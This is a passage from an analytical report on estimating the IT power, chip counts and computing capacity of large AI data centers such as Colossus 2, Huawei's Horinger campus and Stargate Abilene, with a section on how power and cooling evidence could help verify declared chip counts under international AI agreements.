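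Cottier and Bye also give 286 MW as the IT power that the campus's cooling equipment could support if all four buildings were full. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 0.76, the reported rack occupancy of the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. This lowers the total to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI forecasts for when all four buildings are running. That forecast falls to 170 MW without the 46 MW for Building 2, which had shown no sign of operation by November.

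Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 113,000 chips in all. An analyst who took 286 MW as the power in use would scale this up to about 190,000 chips, 68% too many.

The occupancy rate is the weakest part of the estimate. It is an average for a whole district, and an individual building could be full or nearly empty. The 76% is also a share of racks, which may differ from the share of power in use because an AI rack draws many times as much power as an ordinary one. The three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 if half full. Both figures fall within Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

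Outside evidence on how full Chinese data centers are doesn't narrow the range much. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, argued in May 2026 that China's plentiful electricity does not guarantee usable computing capacity or efficient use. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls the assumption that China's data centers are empty lazy, and notes that published estimates of national capacity differ by a factor of 15. Even a reliable national average could not replace evidence about these three buildings.

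Cottier and Bye check the estimate against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the campus would hold between 11 and 12% of them. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but 8% or 15% would be too, so the check mainly rules out a count several times higher.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 starts from a chip count instead of cooling equipment. Building 6, which is under construction, can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950. At 76% occupancy, it would hold 76,000 chips, adding 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. These figures are planned capacity because the building is unfinished, the 100,000 is a reported maximum, and the occupancy rate is taken from the district.

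Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger (1,112,000 H100e against 81,000) but only about four times as many chips. It has 5.6 times the IT power (946 MW against 170 MW), and its Nvidia chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Occupancy also affects the comparison, because Epoch AI adjusts for it at Horinger but not at Colossus 2, where it has SpaceX's own processor counts. Across the full range of uncertainty for Horinger, Colossus 2 has between 8 and 31 times its computing capacity.

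### The announced gigawatt at Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI posted that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May. It said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, "even in winter conditions". *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article, includes both posts and gives the visible cooling capacity as 350 MW.

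Epoch AI had the stronger argument. At about 2.1 kW of IT power each, 550,000 Blackwell chips need about 1,150 MW. Epoch AI says its cooling model could be off by up to a factor of two, but even double its estimate, 700 MW, would be far too little. Cold weather makes dry cooling equipment more effective, but is unlikely to triple its capacity. The cooling evidence can't rule out that xAI already had many more chips in the building, switched off or running slowly.

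The article reports no reply from xAI, only an answer from its chatbot, Grok, that the launch might be phased. That answer is not a company statement and could easily have come from press reports.

According to SpaceX's S-1, the first cluster had about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers. Adding 14% for other IT equipment gives 239 MW, Epoch AI's current estimate for the site in January. If that is right, the 350 MW of cooling was well above the power of the servers in operation.

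Epoch AI later matched a second cluster of 110,000 chips and 220 MW to an image from April 6, which brings its estimate of the site's IT power to 490 MW. It estimates that IT power had reached 946 MW by June 15. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, facility power would have been about 590 to 690 MW in April and 1,140 to 1,320 MW in June, so it probably passed a gigawatt between those dates, as the January post had predicted. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it expected the site to pass a gigawatt in February, which was too optimistic.

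The June figure needs some care because it starts from a plan. The S-1 describes the "next phase of expansion" as at least 220,000 more chips and over 400 more megawatts. Epoch AI calculated that the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, and concluded from this that xAI had completed the phase. Both estimates are below 946 MW, though well within the usual error. If the cooling was the limit, the site could run about 395,000 of the 440,000 chips at full power.

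The growth in turbines is evidence of a large expansion that spring. In a letter to Musk, US congressman Frank Pallone said that the number of turbines serving Colossus 2 rose from 27 on March 24 to 57 on May 9 (Pallone 2026). The state regulator counted 46 in May, but either count implies far more power than in January.

Musk announced April 2026 as the date Colossus 2 would reach 1.5 GW. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put the site at 946 MW of IT power, second to the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 GW in February 2027.

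### Average electricity use and capacity

Even a site full of working servers uses less electricity over a year than its capacity would allow. Epoch AI therefore states that its ranking shows the power a site can draw, which may differ from what it actually draws.

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, calculated the electricity use of 403 large American data centers from May 2024 to April 2025. They compiled each site's power capacity and used satellite images to validate the site data. They then assumed an average utilization of 0.663 for the whole group. The conversion is:

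**yearly electricity use = power capacity × 8,760 hours × utilization**

The sites have an average capacity of about 40 MW and a total capacity of about 16,100 MW. Running at full capacity all year, they would use 141 terawatt-hours. At an average of 66.3% of capacity, they would use 93.6 terawatt-hours, which agrees with the study's figure of 93.66 and is about 2.1% of American electricity. The average site would then draw about 26.5 MW.

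The 93.66 terawatt-hours can't serve as a check on the capacities, because it comes from them and not from electricity meters.

Applying a group average to a single site is also risky. Suppose a utility bill shows that a data center draws 100 MW on average. At the study's average rate, its capacity would be 151 MW. At 80% utilization, which is reasonable for AI training, it would be 125 MW, and at 50%, which is common for cloud computing, it would be 200 MW. If a third of the building is empty, the capacity could be larger still. From the bill alone, we can conclude only that the site can draw at least 100 MW.

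Press reports often treat a data center's power capacity as its average use. 3DTested estimates that Colossus 2, at 1.3 to 1.4 GW, would use about 1.7 times as much power as San Diego, but that figure compares the site's capacity with the city's average use of about 800 MW. At 80% utilization, a 1.35 GW site would average 1.08 GW, or about 1.35 times San Diego's use.

The type of computing can also be misreported. *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin* (Shah, 2026) calls the 403 sites AI data centers, but the study describes hyperscale sites that also serve cloud computing, online shopping and social networks. If the 16,100 MW were facility power, the basic formula with a peak PUE of 1.2 would give more than 9 million H100s. Most of those chips would not exist if the sites mainly hold ordinary servers.

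## How errors compound and how independent estimates are combined

A chip count depends on several uncertain numbers, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. Suppose an analyst knows that a site can draw 200 MW. A peak PUE of 1.3 leaves 154 MW for IT equipment, enough for about 74,000 chips in GB200 racks at 2.09 kW each, or about 106,000 H100s at 1.45 kW each. If servers fill only three quarters of the designed capacity, the site holds about 55,000 GB200-generation chips or 80,000 H100s.

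The 75% occupancy is an assumption for this example. The PUE of 1.3 matches the average in Epoch AI's database, whose 96 sites together have 19.6 GW of facility power and 15.1 GW of IT power.

### Why errors add in logarithms

The formula multiplies and divides, so its errors multiply too. If the analyst overestimates IT power by 30% and occupancy by 20%, the chip count comes out 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times too high. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

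**ln(chips) = ln(IT power) − ln(power per chip) + ln(occupancy)**

The logarithms of 1.3 and 1.2 are 0.26 and 0.18, and their sum, 0.44, is the logarithm of 1.56. Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are also the same size on a logarithmic scale. Estimates of double and half the true count are equally far from it, although their percentage errors are +100% and −50%. Epoch AI now models the uncertainty in chip prices with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

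The *spread* of a term here means the standard deviation of its logarithm. With a spread of 0.10, about two thirds of estimates fall within roughly 10% of the truth. If the errors are independent, an overestimate in one term often meets an underestimate in another, so the combined spread is smaller than the sum of the parts:

**combined spread² = (IT power spread)² + (power per chip spread)² + (occupancy spread)²**

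*Combining uncertainty components*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the same rule for any product of uncorrelated quantities, but uses relative uncertainties instead of logarithms. This approximation works well for small errors, while the logarithmic version also holds for large ones.

| Term | Spread | 90% range, either way | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 0.26 | Factor of 1.5 | Epoch AI's validation |
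| Power per chip | 0.20 | Factor of 1.4 | Assumption |
| Occupancy | 0.15 | Factor of 1.3 | Assumption |
| Combined | 0.36 | Factor of 1.8 | Calculated, if errors are independent |

Only the spread for IT power is based on data. It comes from Epoch AI's expectation that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, and the natural logarithm of 1.4 is 0.34, so the spread is 0.34 / 1.28, or 0.26. This already includes any error in peak PUE that affects IT power, so a separate term would count that error twice. The other two spreads are illustrative, and a different site could justify larger or smaller ones.

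For a 90% range, multiplying the combined spread of 0.36 by 1.645 and exponentiating the result gives a factor of 1.8 either way. The example site would then hold about 30,000 to 100,000 GB200-generation chips, with a central estimate of 55,000.

A common shortcut, setting every term to its own 90% limit at once, gives a factor of 2.7 and a range of about 20,000 to 150,000 chips. If the errors are independent, the true count would fall outside that range at only about one site in 180, so calling it a 90% range would greatly overstate the uncertainty.

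The factor of 1.8 may be slightly optimistic for a site with few records. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Huawei's Horinger campus, 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, corresponds to a spread of about 0.41.

### Which terms matter most

In the example, IT power accounts for 52% of the squared spread, power per chip for 31% and occupancy for 17%. Learning the exact IT power would narrow the 90% range from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 1.5, while learning the exact occupancy would narrow it only to 1.7.

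These shares assume that the analyst has identified the chip. Uncertainty about the chip type doesn't fit a bell curve, because the hall contains one model or another and nothing in between. If the example site might hold either H100s or GB200s, the analyst should report both estimates, 80,000 H100s or 55,000 GB200s. The average, about 67,000, would be right only for a particular mixture of the two.

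The table below varies one term at a time for the 200 MW site and gives the highest result divided by the lowest.

| Uncertain term | Values considered | Effect on chip count | Effect on H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia generation | H100, GB200 or Rubin | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| TPU generation | v6e or v7 | 2.5 | About 1 |
| Occupancy | 50% to 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| IT power | 110 to 215 MW | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Power management | None, or enough for 40% more chips | 1.4 | Up to 1.4 |
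| Peak PUE | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| IT overhead | 1.09 to 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Chip generation has the largest effect on the chip count. It has an even larger effect on computing capacity at a site with Nvidia chips, but almost none at a Google site where the choice is between the two TPU generations.

A site can have more power and more chips than another but less computing capacity. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power and an estimated 818,000 H100e, while Colossus 2 has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. If New Carlisle contains only Trainium2s, at 0.66 H100e each, it holds about 1.2 million chips, nearly three times as many as Colossus 2.

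For unfinished sites, almost half of a forecast can depend on which chip is assumed. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* forecasts that a campus Microsoft acquired in Abilene will have 1,481,000 H100e on 672 MW in late 2027. With GB200-generation chips, the same power would support about 813,000 H100e.

### Errors that repeat from site to site

Errors in counting fans or dating a building differ from site to site, so over many sites the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A wrong default PUE or a wrong power rating for a common chip affects every site estimate that uses it, so adding sites does not shrink the resulting error in the total.

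Suppose the example's spread of 0.36 consists of a random part of 0.30 and a shared part of 0.20 (the squares, 0.09 and 0.04, add to 0.13, which is about 0.36 squared). Over 96 sites of equal size, the random part falls to 0.30 / √96, or 0.03, while the shared part stays at 0.20. The 90% range for the total is a factor of 1.4 either way. An analyst who treated the whole 0.36 as random would report a range of only about 6% either way.

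Real sites differ in size, so their random errors cancel less fully than they would if the sites were equally large. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database account for about 26% of the IT power it lists, and a mistake about any of them would noticeably change the total.

The same problem occurs within a campus of identical buildings, just as it does with rows of identical chillers.

One wrong belief can also distort two terms of the formula. An analyst who mistakes an air-cooled hall for a liquid-cooled one might choose a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 and lower the power per chip by 7% to leave out the server fans. Both choices raise the chip count, together by about 25%. NIST's general formula has an extra term for such correlations, which increases the combined spread when two errors tend to push the count in the same direction. If all the errors in the example always moved together,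 the spreads would add up to 0.61, and the range would be the same factor of 2.7 that results from setting every term to its limit.

An error shared by two estimates matters less when they are compared. If the assumed power of a GB200 is 10% too low, the estimated chip counts of two GB200 sites are both about 11% too high, but the ratio between them is still correct. An analyst can therefore know that one site has twice as many chips as another without knowing either count accurately.

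Some errors come from misunderstanding the site, and a calculated uncertainty range does not account for them. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed five conventional data centers and a tent-like building from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus campus. It had assumed that these buildings held AI chips, but an expert told it they did not. The projected capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, even though no measurement of power or cooling had changed.

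### Combining readings of the same quantity

Two estimates of the same quantity are usually better than one, and the more precise estimate should count for more. The standard method weights each by one over the square of its spread. Suppose a contract points to 150 MW of IT power with a spread of 0.13, and chillers point to 170 MW with a spread of 0.26. The chiller estimate has twice the spread, so it gets a quarter of the weight that the contract gets:

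**ln(IT power) = 0.8 × ln(150) + 0.2 × ln(170)**

The result is 154 MW, with a spread of 0.12. The chiller estimate barely improves the precision, but it helps check whether the contract describes what the developer built.

Before averaging, the analyst should check that the estimates are compatible. The logarithms of 150 and 170 differ by 0.13, well within the 0.29 expected from the two spreads. If the chillers had implied 350 MW, the difference would have been 0.85, almost three times the expected amount, and an average of 178 MW would have hidden a mistake that the analyst needed to find. Epoch AI's 1.5 GW result for the Fairwater building in Wisconsin was a similar warning.

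The estimates must also refer to the same point in the power chain. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch AI lists 850 MW from cooling and 900 MW from turbines. Its figure from the number of chips is about 830 MW for the GPU servers alone, and the matching figure for IT power is 946 MW. The IT figure is about 11% above the cooling estimate, so using the GPU server figure instead would make the chip and cooling estimates look closer than they are.

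Agreement between two analysts can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in September. Both concluded that the chillers could support about 200 MW. The difference of two could be a counting error or two new machines, so the counts confirm each other well, but they are much weaker confirmation of the 200 MW because both groups could have misjudged the capacity of the same model of chiller. The cluster that started in October needed about 239 MW of IT power, so unless xAI added cooling in the meantime, both estimates were about 16% too low.

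Shared data weakens confirmation in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists study of Colossus 1 builds on information that members of Epoch AI's project had collected, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if each had collected its data independently.

### Why limits can't be averaged

The contract with the utility, the transformers and the cooling equipment each set a limit on the site, and the lowest one determines how many chips it can run. Suppose a site has a 300 MW contract, transformers with a firm capacity of 190 MW, and chillers that can remove 165 MW of heat. At a peak PUE of 1.3 and a cooling overhead of 1.1, these limits correspond to different amounts of IT power:

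| Equipment or contract | Capacity | IT power it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Utility contract | 300 MW | 231 MW |
| Transformers | 190 MW | 146 MW |
| Chillers | 165 MW | 150 MW |

The average of the last column is 176 MW, which is more than the transformers or the chillers could support. The correct limit is 146 MW. Comparing the capacities without converting them would wrongly identify the chillers as the lowest limit.

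Supplies that can run at the same time must be summed before this comparison. At Colossus 1, the 300 MW of grid power that Cleanview counts would support 250 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Adding the 198 MW of turbines raises that to 415 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW lies between the two, so it is possible only if the turbines or batteries cover part of the peak, or if the servers stay below their rated power.

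Cooling is the lowest limit in Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in February 2027, but it counts only about 1,390 MW of existing and planned cooling. It assumes mobile coolers will make up the difference. Without them, the site could run about 9% fewer chips at full power.

Taking the lowest of several uncertain limits tends to underestimate the true limit. Suppose a site's contract, transformers and cooling would each allow 150 MW of IT power, and an analyst estimates each with a spread of 0.26. At least one estimate will probably be too low by chance, and the lowest of the three will typically be about 120 MW. When the limits are closer together than their likely errors, the analyst should therefore extend the range upward from the lowest estimate. This bias matters much less when one limit is far below the others, for example when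 half of a site's chillers are missing.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Crusoe developed it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI compared six sources' estimates of facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest. Epoch AI's choice is close to the bottom of the range, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 163 MW. Choosing a value by judgment is reasonable here because the sources differ in quality and some measure limits rather than actual needs. A plain average would weight a backup plant's rating the same as a contract.

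At 147 MW each, the campus's eight buildings total 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe announced. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 for operators other than hyperscalers, 147 MW leaves 105 MW of IT power, enough for about 50,200 GB200-generation chips. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reports a design of up to 50,000 chips per building, which matches this estimate. At the same PUE, the full range of 139 to 190 MW would give about 47,500 to 65,000 chips. At the hyperscaler default of 1.2, 147 MW would give about 58,600 chips, 17% more than the design.

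The confidence this agreement deserves depends on where each number came from. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts IT power at 103 MW per building, a figure Crusoe had reported. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered, which is exactly 103 MW per building.

Two companies independently measuring the power of six buildings would be unlikely to get the same result to the megawatt, so Oracle was probably repeating the design or contract figure. Its statement is still valuable evidence that the figure means IT power and that the buildings were ready for use, but it isn't a second measurement of their capacity.

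The estimate based on chips is not fully independent either. Fifty thousand chips at 2.09 kW each need 104.5 MW, which is within 2% of 103 MW. The chip count and the power figure both describe Crusoe's design, so their agreement mainly confirms that the design is consistent. They would still match if Oracle had installed fewer chips.

The substations provide physical evidence, although engineers sized them for the same plan. Epoch AI identifies a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW one, which together equal Crusoe's 1.2 GW, or 150 MW per building. Mortenson, the contractor that built them, mentions five main transformers and a spare that is in service. If the spare is a sixth transformer, the larger substation can supply its full gigawatt with one unit out. If it is one of the five, the two substations together can supply only about 1 GW with one unit out, or 125 MW per building, which is below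 all six of Epoch AI's estimates.

The total depends on whether gas turbines are counted. According to the construction magazine ENR, the 200 MW substation could not supply the project adequately, so the developers added a 340 MW gas plant. Adding that plant to both substations gives 1,540 MW, or about 193 MW per building, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. If the plant becomes a reserve once the grid connection is complete, the better estimate is 150 MW per building, which excludes the plant.

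The power supply also helps estimate when buildings became operational. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but by its own estimate they need about 294 MW at full load. The buildings therefore needed the turbines, the larger substation or a lighter load. Mortenson energized the first new transformer by December 19, 2025, five days before Epoch AI's estimated date for the second building to become fully operational. Epoch AI based its estimate on a construction filing and satellite images, so the transformer separately supports that date.

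The chillers are the best independent evidence of capacity, because Epoch AI can count them from above and estimate their cooling capacity from product specifications without using Crusoe's announcements. This estimate would not be fully independent if Epoch AI used Abilene's reported power to tune its cooling model, because the model would then partly reproduce the number it was supposed to check.

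The final range depends heavily on how many of the estimates are independent. If six estimates each had a spread of 0.26 and were all independent, their average would have a 90% range of 19% either way. If they came from only two independent origins, the range would be about 35%. If all six repeated one original figure, it would be 53%, the same as for a single estimate. At Abilene, the developer's design and the chiller count are clearly separate origins, so 35% is a more reasonable guide than 19%.

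Company statements were more useful for determining how many buildings were running. Epoch AI had expected four to be operating by April 1, 2026. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to late May. During those weeks, an estimate based on the earlier forecast would have counted twice as many chips as were running, a larger error than the disagreement about power per building. The number of running chips can change quickly at a site growing that fast, so an estimate should always include a date.

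### Checking site totals against chip sales

Chip sales provide an upper limit for checking these estimates, because data centers can't contain more chips than manufacturers have made. Epoch AI adds up the H100e at the sites it tracks and divides by an estimate of the total computing capacity that chipmakers have sold. On December 3, 2026, the result was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

A result above 100% would prove that something was wrong, but a result of 46% is compatible with large errors. If Epoch AI had underestimated every site by half, true coverage would be 92%, which is still possible. If it had overestimated every site by a factor of two, true coverage would be 23%, and the remaining chips could be in data centers outside the database. The check mainly detects large underestimates of sales or large overestimates of sites, and only when their combined effect pushes coverage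 past 100%.

It is even weaker evidence about a single site. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and the total has grown since. If Abilene held only half of its estimated 1,019,000 H100e, global coverage would fall by less than three percentage points.

Changes in coverage are probably more reliable than its level, because a consistent error in chip power or sales would affect successive estimates in nearly the same way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates coverage at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026 and 46% across 96 sites in December. Sales grew between the two dates, which helps explain why ten more sites added only two percentage points.

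Epoch AI's sales estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's reported revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For example, it assumes that a GB200-generation chip sells for $33,000 to $42,000. The highest price gives 21% fewer chips than the lowest.

Nvidia's chief executive provided a rare test of this method by disclosing shipments through October 2025, excluding China:

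| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The total is more accurate than the Hopper or Blackwell estimate alone because their errors have opposite signs. The revenue is fixed, so assigning too much of it to Hopper leaves too little for Blackwell. The errors cancel less well in H100 equivalents (H100e), where the model's total is about 7% too low because each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 Hoppers.

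Price errors don't cancel in this way. Epoch AI found that a bug had made its model use higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered its estimates of the number of chips sold. A price that is too high makes every site look like a larger share of the world's supply, even if the analyst has sized each site correctly.

Sales and site totals also count slightly different things. Sales data covers chips that are ready to install, including some that may spend months in storage or in an unfinished hall. If the world's stock doubles every year, chips from the latest quarter make up about 16% of it, so even a one-quarter delay would affect the comparison. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock includes retired chips, which makes it slightly too high, and omits smaller manufacturers, which makes it too low.

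The check is stronger when the analyst can limit it to one owner, one type of chip and one date. Even then, a large supply can make it uninformative. The 50,000 chips in Abilene's first building were less than 2% of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, so total sales could not have cast doubt on that count. Comparing the count with Oracle's own purchases would be a much better test.

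Ownership data is less certain than total sales. Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. Nvidia's revenue includes the original sale of those chips, so they are part of the world total, but the ownership data may assign them to the wrong company or country.

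## What a power-based estimate can show about a declared number of chips

Suppose a government has signed an agreement limiting AI development and declares that a known site holds 100,000 chips in GB200 racks. Another government doubts the number but has no access to the building. It can still calculate how much power and cooling that many chips need, compare the result with the capacity of the equipment outside, and judge whether the difference is larger than the estimate's likely error.

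### Testing a declaration of 100,000 chips

At 2.09 kW each, the 100,000 declared chips need 209 MW of IT power to run at full rating. The site should therefore have about 250 to 290 MW of facility power, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, and about 230 MW of cooling capacity, assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1. An estimate of 220 MW of IT power from the chillers would give the analyst no reason to doubt the declaration, but an estimate of 500 MW would be hard to reconcile with it.

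For the cases in between, the analyst needs a threshold. At Epoch AI's expected accuracy, with 80% of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4, the spread is 0.263. To flag no more than 5% of honest sites for having too much power, the analyst should flag only estimates more than 1.645 spreads above the declared value:

**threshold = declared IT power × exp(1.645 × 0.263) = declared IT power × 1.54**

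For this site the threshold is 322 MW, enough for 154,000 chips. A site that really held 154,000 would still escape half the time, because its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance of a flag rises slowly with the true number:

| Chips the site is built for and holds | Chance that the estimate exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| 100,000, as declared | 5% |
| 125,000 | 21% |
| 150,000 | 46% |
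| 200,000 | 84% |
| 250,000 | 97% |

A stricter standard of proof makes cheating harder to detect. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the threshold to 1.84 times the declared number of chips, which reduces the chance of catching a site with twice the declared number from 84% to 62%.

These figures cover only the error in IT power. They hold only if the declared chip type is correct and the owner sized the building for the chips now inside. An honest owner who built for 200,000 chips and has installed 100,000 so far would fail the test 84% of the time. A useful declaration therefore has to include the site's designed IT power and which halls are still empty, so the analyst can test capacity separately from the number of chips.

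The 5% rate also assumes that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. A mistake like Epoch AI's at Fairwater would raise a false alarm about an honest owner. And Epoch AI checked its accuracy at commercial sites, whose owners had no treaty to evade.

To check a declaration, the estimate must not depend on it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note that 110,000 GB200 GPUs were operational at a site. Epoch AI based this conclusion partly on earlier tweets from Elon Musk. That is a sensible way to build a database, but the result can't be used to check a declaration by Musk's company.

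Even a flag that meets all these conditions is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose an agreement covers 100 sites, five of which hold twice as many chips as declared. The test would flag about four of those five and about five of the 95 honestly declared sites, so slightly more than half of the flagged sites would be honestly declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. A government could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive verification, ask for a temporary pause in the site's computing or impose partial penalties. A power estimate alone could justify a request for clarification or an inspection, but it would hardly justify a penalty.

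An error of 54,000 chips might be acceptable under a loose cap on a country's total computing capacity. It would be far too large for the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 54,000 GB200-generation chips would reach that total in about two hours. The draft would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and no estimate from chillers or substations could check that limit.

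### What meters and inspectors add

A good electricity meter is accurate to within about 1%, so metering the IT supply removes most of the error in the power figure. But the meter measures power drawn, and training jobs may peak anywhere from 73% to 97% of rated power, so a peak reading of 209 MW would be consistent with about 103,000 to 137,000 running chips.

Inspectors could narrow that range by asking the operator to run all the declared chips at full load while they read the meter. H100s came within 1% of their rated power in a stress test by Vercellino and colleagues. The full-load reading would give inspectors a baseline for the site, and a later peak well above it would suggest that additional chips were running. Assuming a remaining spread of 0.05, the threshold would fall from 154,000 chips to about 109,000.

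Baker and colleagues propose going further by putting power sensors on the chips or racks. Inspectors would compare the readings with the operator's declared work. Chips that used more power than that work needed, or that seemed to do it unusually slowly, might be running something else as well. This site would need 100,000 sensors to measure every chip separately, or about 1,400 to measure every rack, though the per-rack readings would have larger errors.

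Even with sensors, an estimate's margin of error could hide a violation. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error is 5,000 chips, which could be enough for the large-scale AI development the agreement is meant to control. Baker and colleagues define such development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months.

Counting the chips avoids the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The declared chips would fill 1,389 racks of 72. Inspectors could count the racks and open a random sample to check the contents. If 5% of the racks, holding about 5,000 chips, didn't match the declaration, a sample of 59 racks would have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatched rack. An estimate from cooling equipment could miss a surplus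 of more than ten times that many chips.

Power data would still be useful between inspections. A clear rise in power use above the site's earlier readings, or new chillers or transformers in a satellite image, would be a good reason to bring the next inspection forward.

### Too little power and too much

Power evidence is strongest when it shows that a site can't do what its owner claims. Suppose the owner declares 100,000 GB200-generation chips, but the grid connection, on-site generation and cooling together allow only 60 MW of IT power. The site can then run at most about 28,700 of them at full rated power. The other 71,300 must be switched off, in storage, running below their rated power or at another site.

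A government might overstate the number of chips at a known site to account for chips that it has moved to a secret one. If it declares 100,000 chips, an estimate is suspiciously low when it falls below 65,000 chips (136 MW), which is the declared value divided by 1.54. If 30,000 of the chips had been moved and the site's equipment matched the 70,000 that remained, the test would detect the shortfall only 39% of the time. If the owner left the original chillers and transformers in place, the estimate would reflect the old capacity, and the test would detect the shortfall about 5% of the time.

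Power capping weakens the low-power test further, because the analyst would have to lower the threshold to allow for it and would then miss more shortfalls.

A low power reading is most conclusive when an agreement requires chips to be off. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the superintelligence treaty would require hardware to be powered off, and continuously verified as off, wherever other methods couldn't provide assurance. If all 100,000 chips were idling at 12% of their rated power, the site's IT equipment would draw about 25 MW. A reading of 1 MW would rule that out if the meter covered every source of electricity.

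Ample power doesn't prove that a site holds the declared number of chips. A site with 209 MW of IT capacity could hold the declared 100,000 chips, ordinary servers or empty racks. Chips in a storeroom draw no power, so neither an image nor a meter can reveal them.

The declared chip type is just as hard to confirm. The same 209 MW could run about 58,000 Rubin chips at full rating. The owner would then have 42% fewer chips than declared, but a computing capacity of about 515,000 H100e instead of 253,000. The declaration could therefore be wrong about capacity by a factor of two without any discrepancy in power or cooling. One site can also contain several chip models. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site will use four kinds of TPU, so a declaration for such a site would need to give the number of each kind in each building.

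Inspectors can also learn little from power draw about the work the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think that patterns in power draw might distinguish training from serving users, but consider them too coarse to check compliance with rules against specific kinds of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar judgment for cases where a state tries to deceive the inspectors. It suggests that the method might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power patterns of known jobs.

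### Heim and Pilz's doubts about imagery

The Federation of American Scientists presents its study partly as a reply to doubts Heim and Pilz raised in late 2024 about using satellite images to determine the number of chips, their type and power consumption. The Federation accepts some of these doubts but defends broad estimates of capacity.

Heim and Pilz are right about chip type and power consumption, which better images of a roof or a chiller wouldn't reveal. But a capacity estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. No public database of such estimates existed when Heim and Pilz were writing.

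Epoch AI estimated the IT power of xAI's Colossus 1 at 340 MW. If that estimate were independent and all the chips were H100s, any declaration from about 152,000 to 361,000 chips would pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate in each direction. The reported 220,000 is well inside that range. The estimate would therefore be precise enough to flag a declaration of 50,000 or a million chips, but not to distinguish 200,000 from 300,000.

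The Federation's best examples concern things visible from above. Anyone comparing the aerial photographs of Colossus 1 with xAI's permit application could see the extra turbines without a statistical test. An agreement could therefore require owners to declare their chillers, transformers and generators along with their chips. Analysts could then check much of the declaration by counting equipment, and would need the uncertain conversion from equipment to chips only for the rest.

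### The place of power evidence in verification proposals

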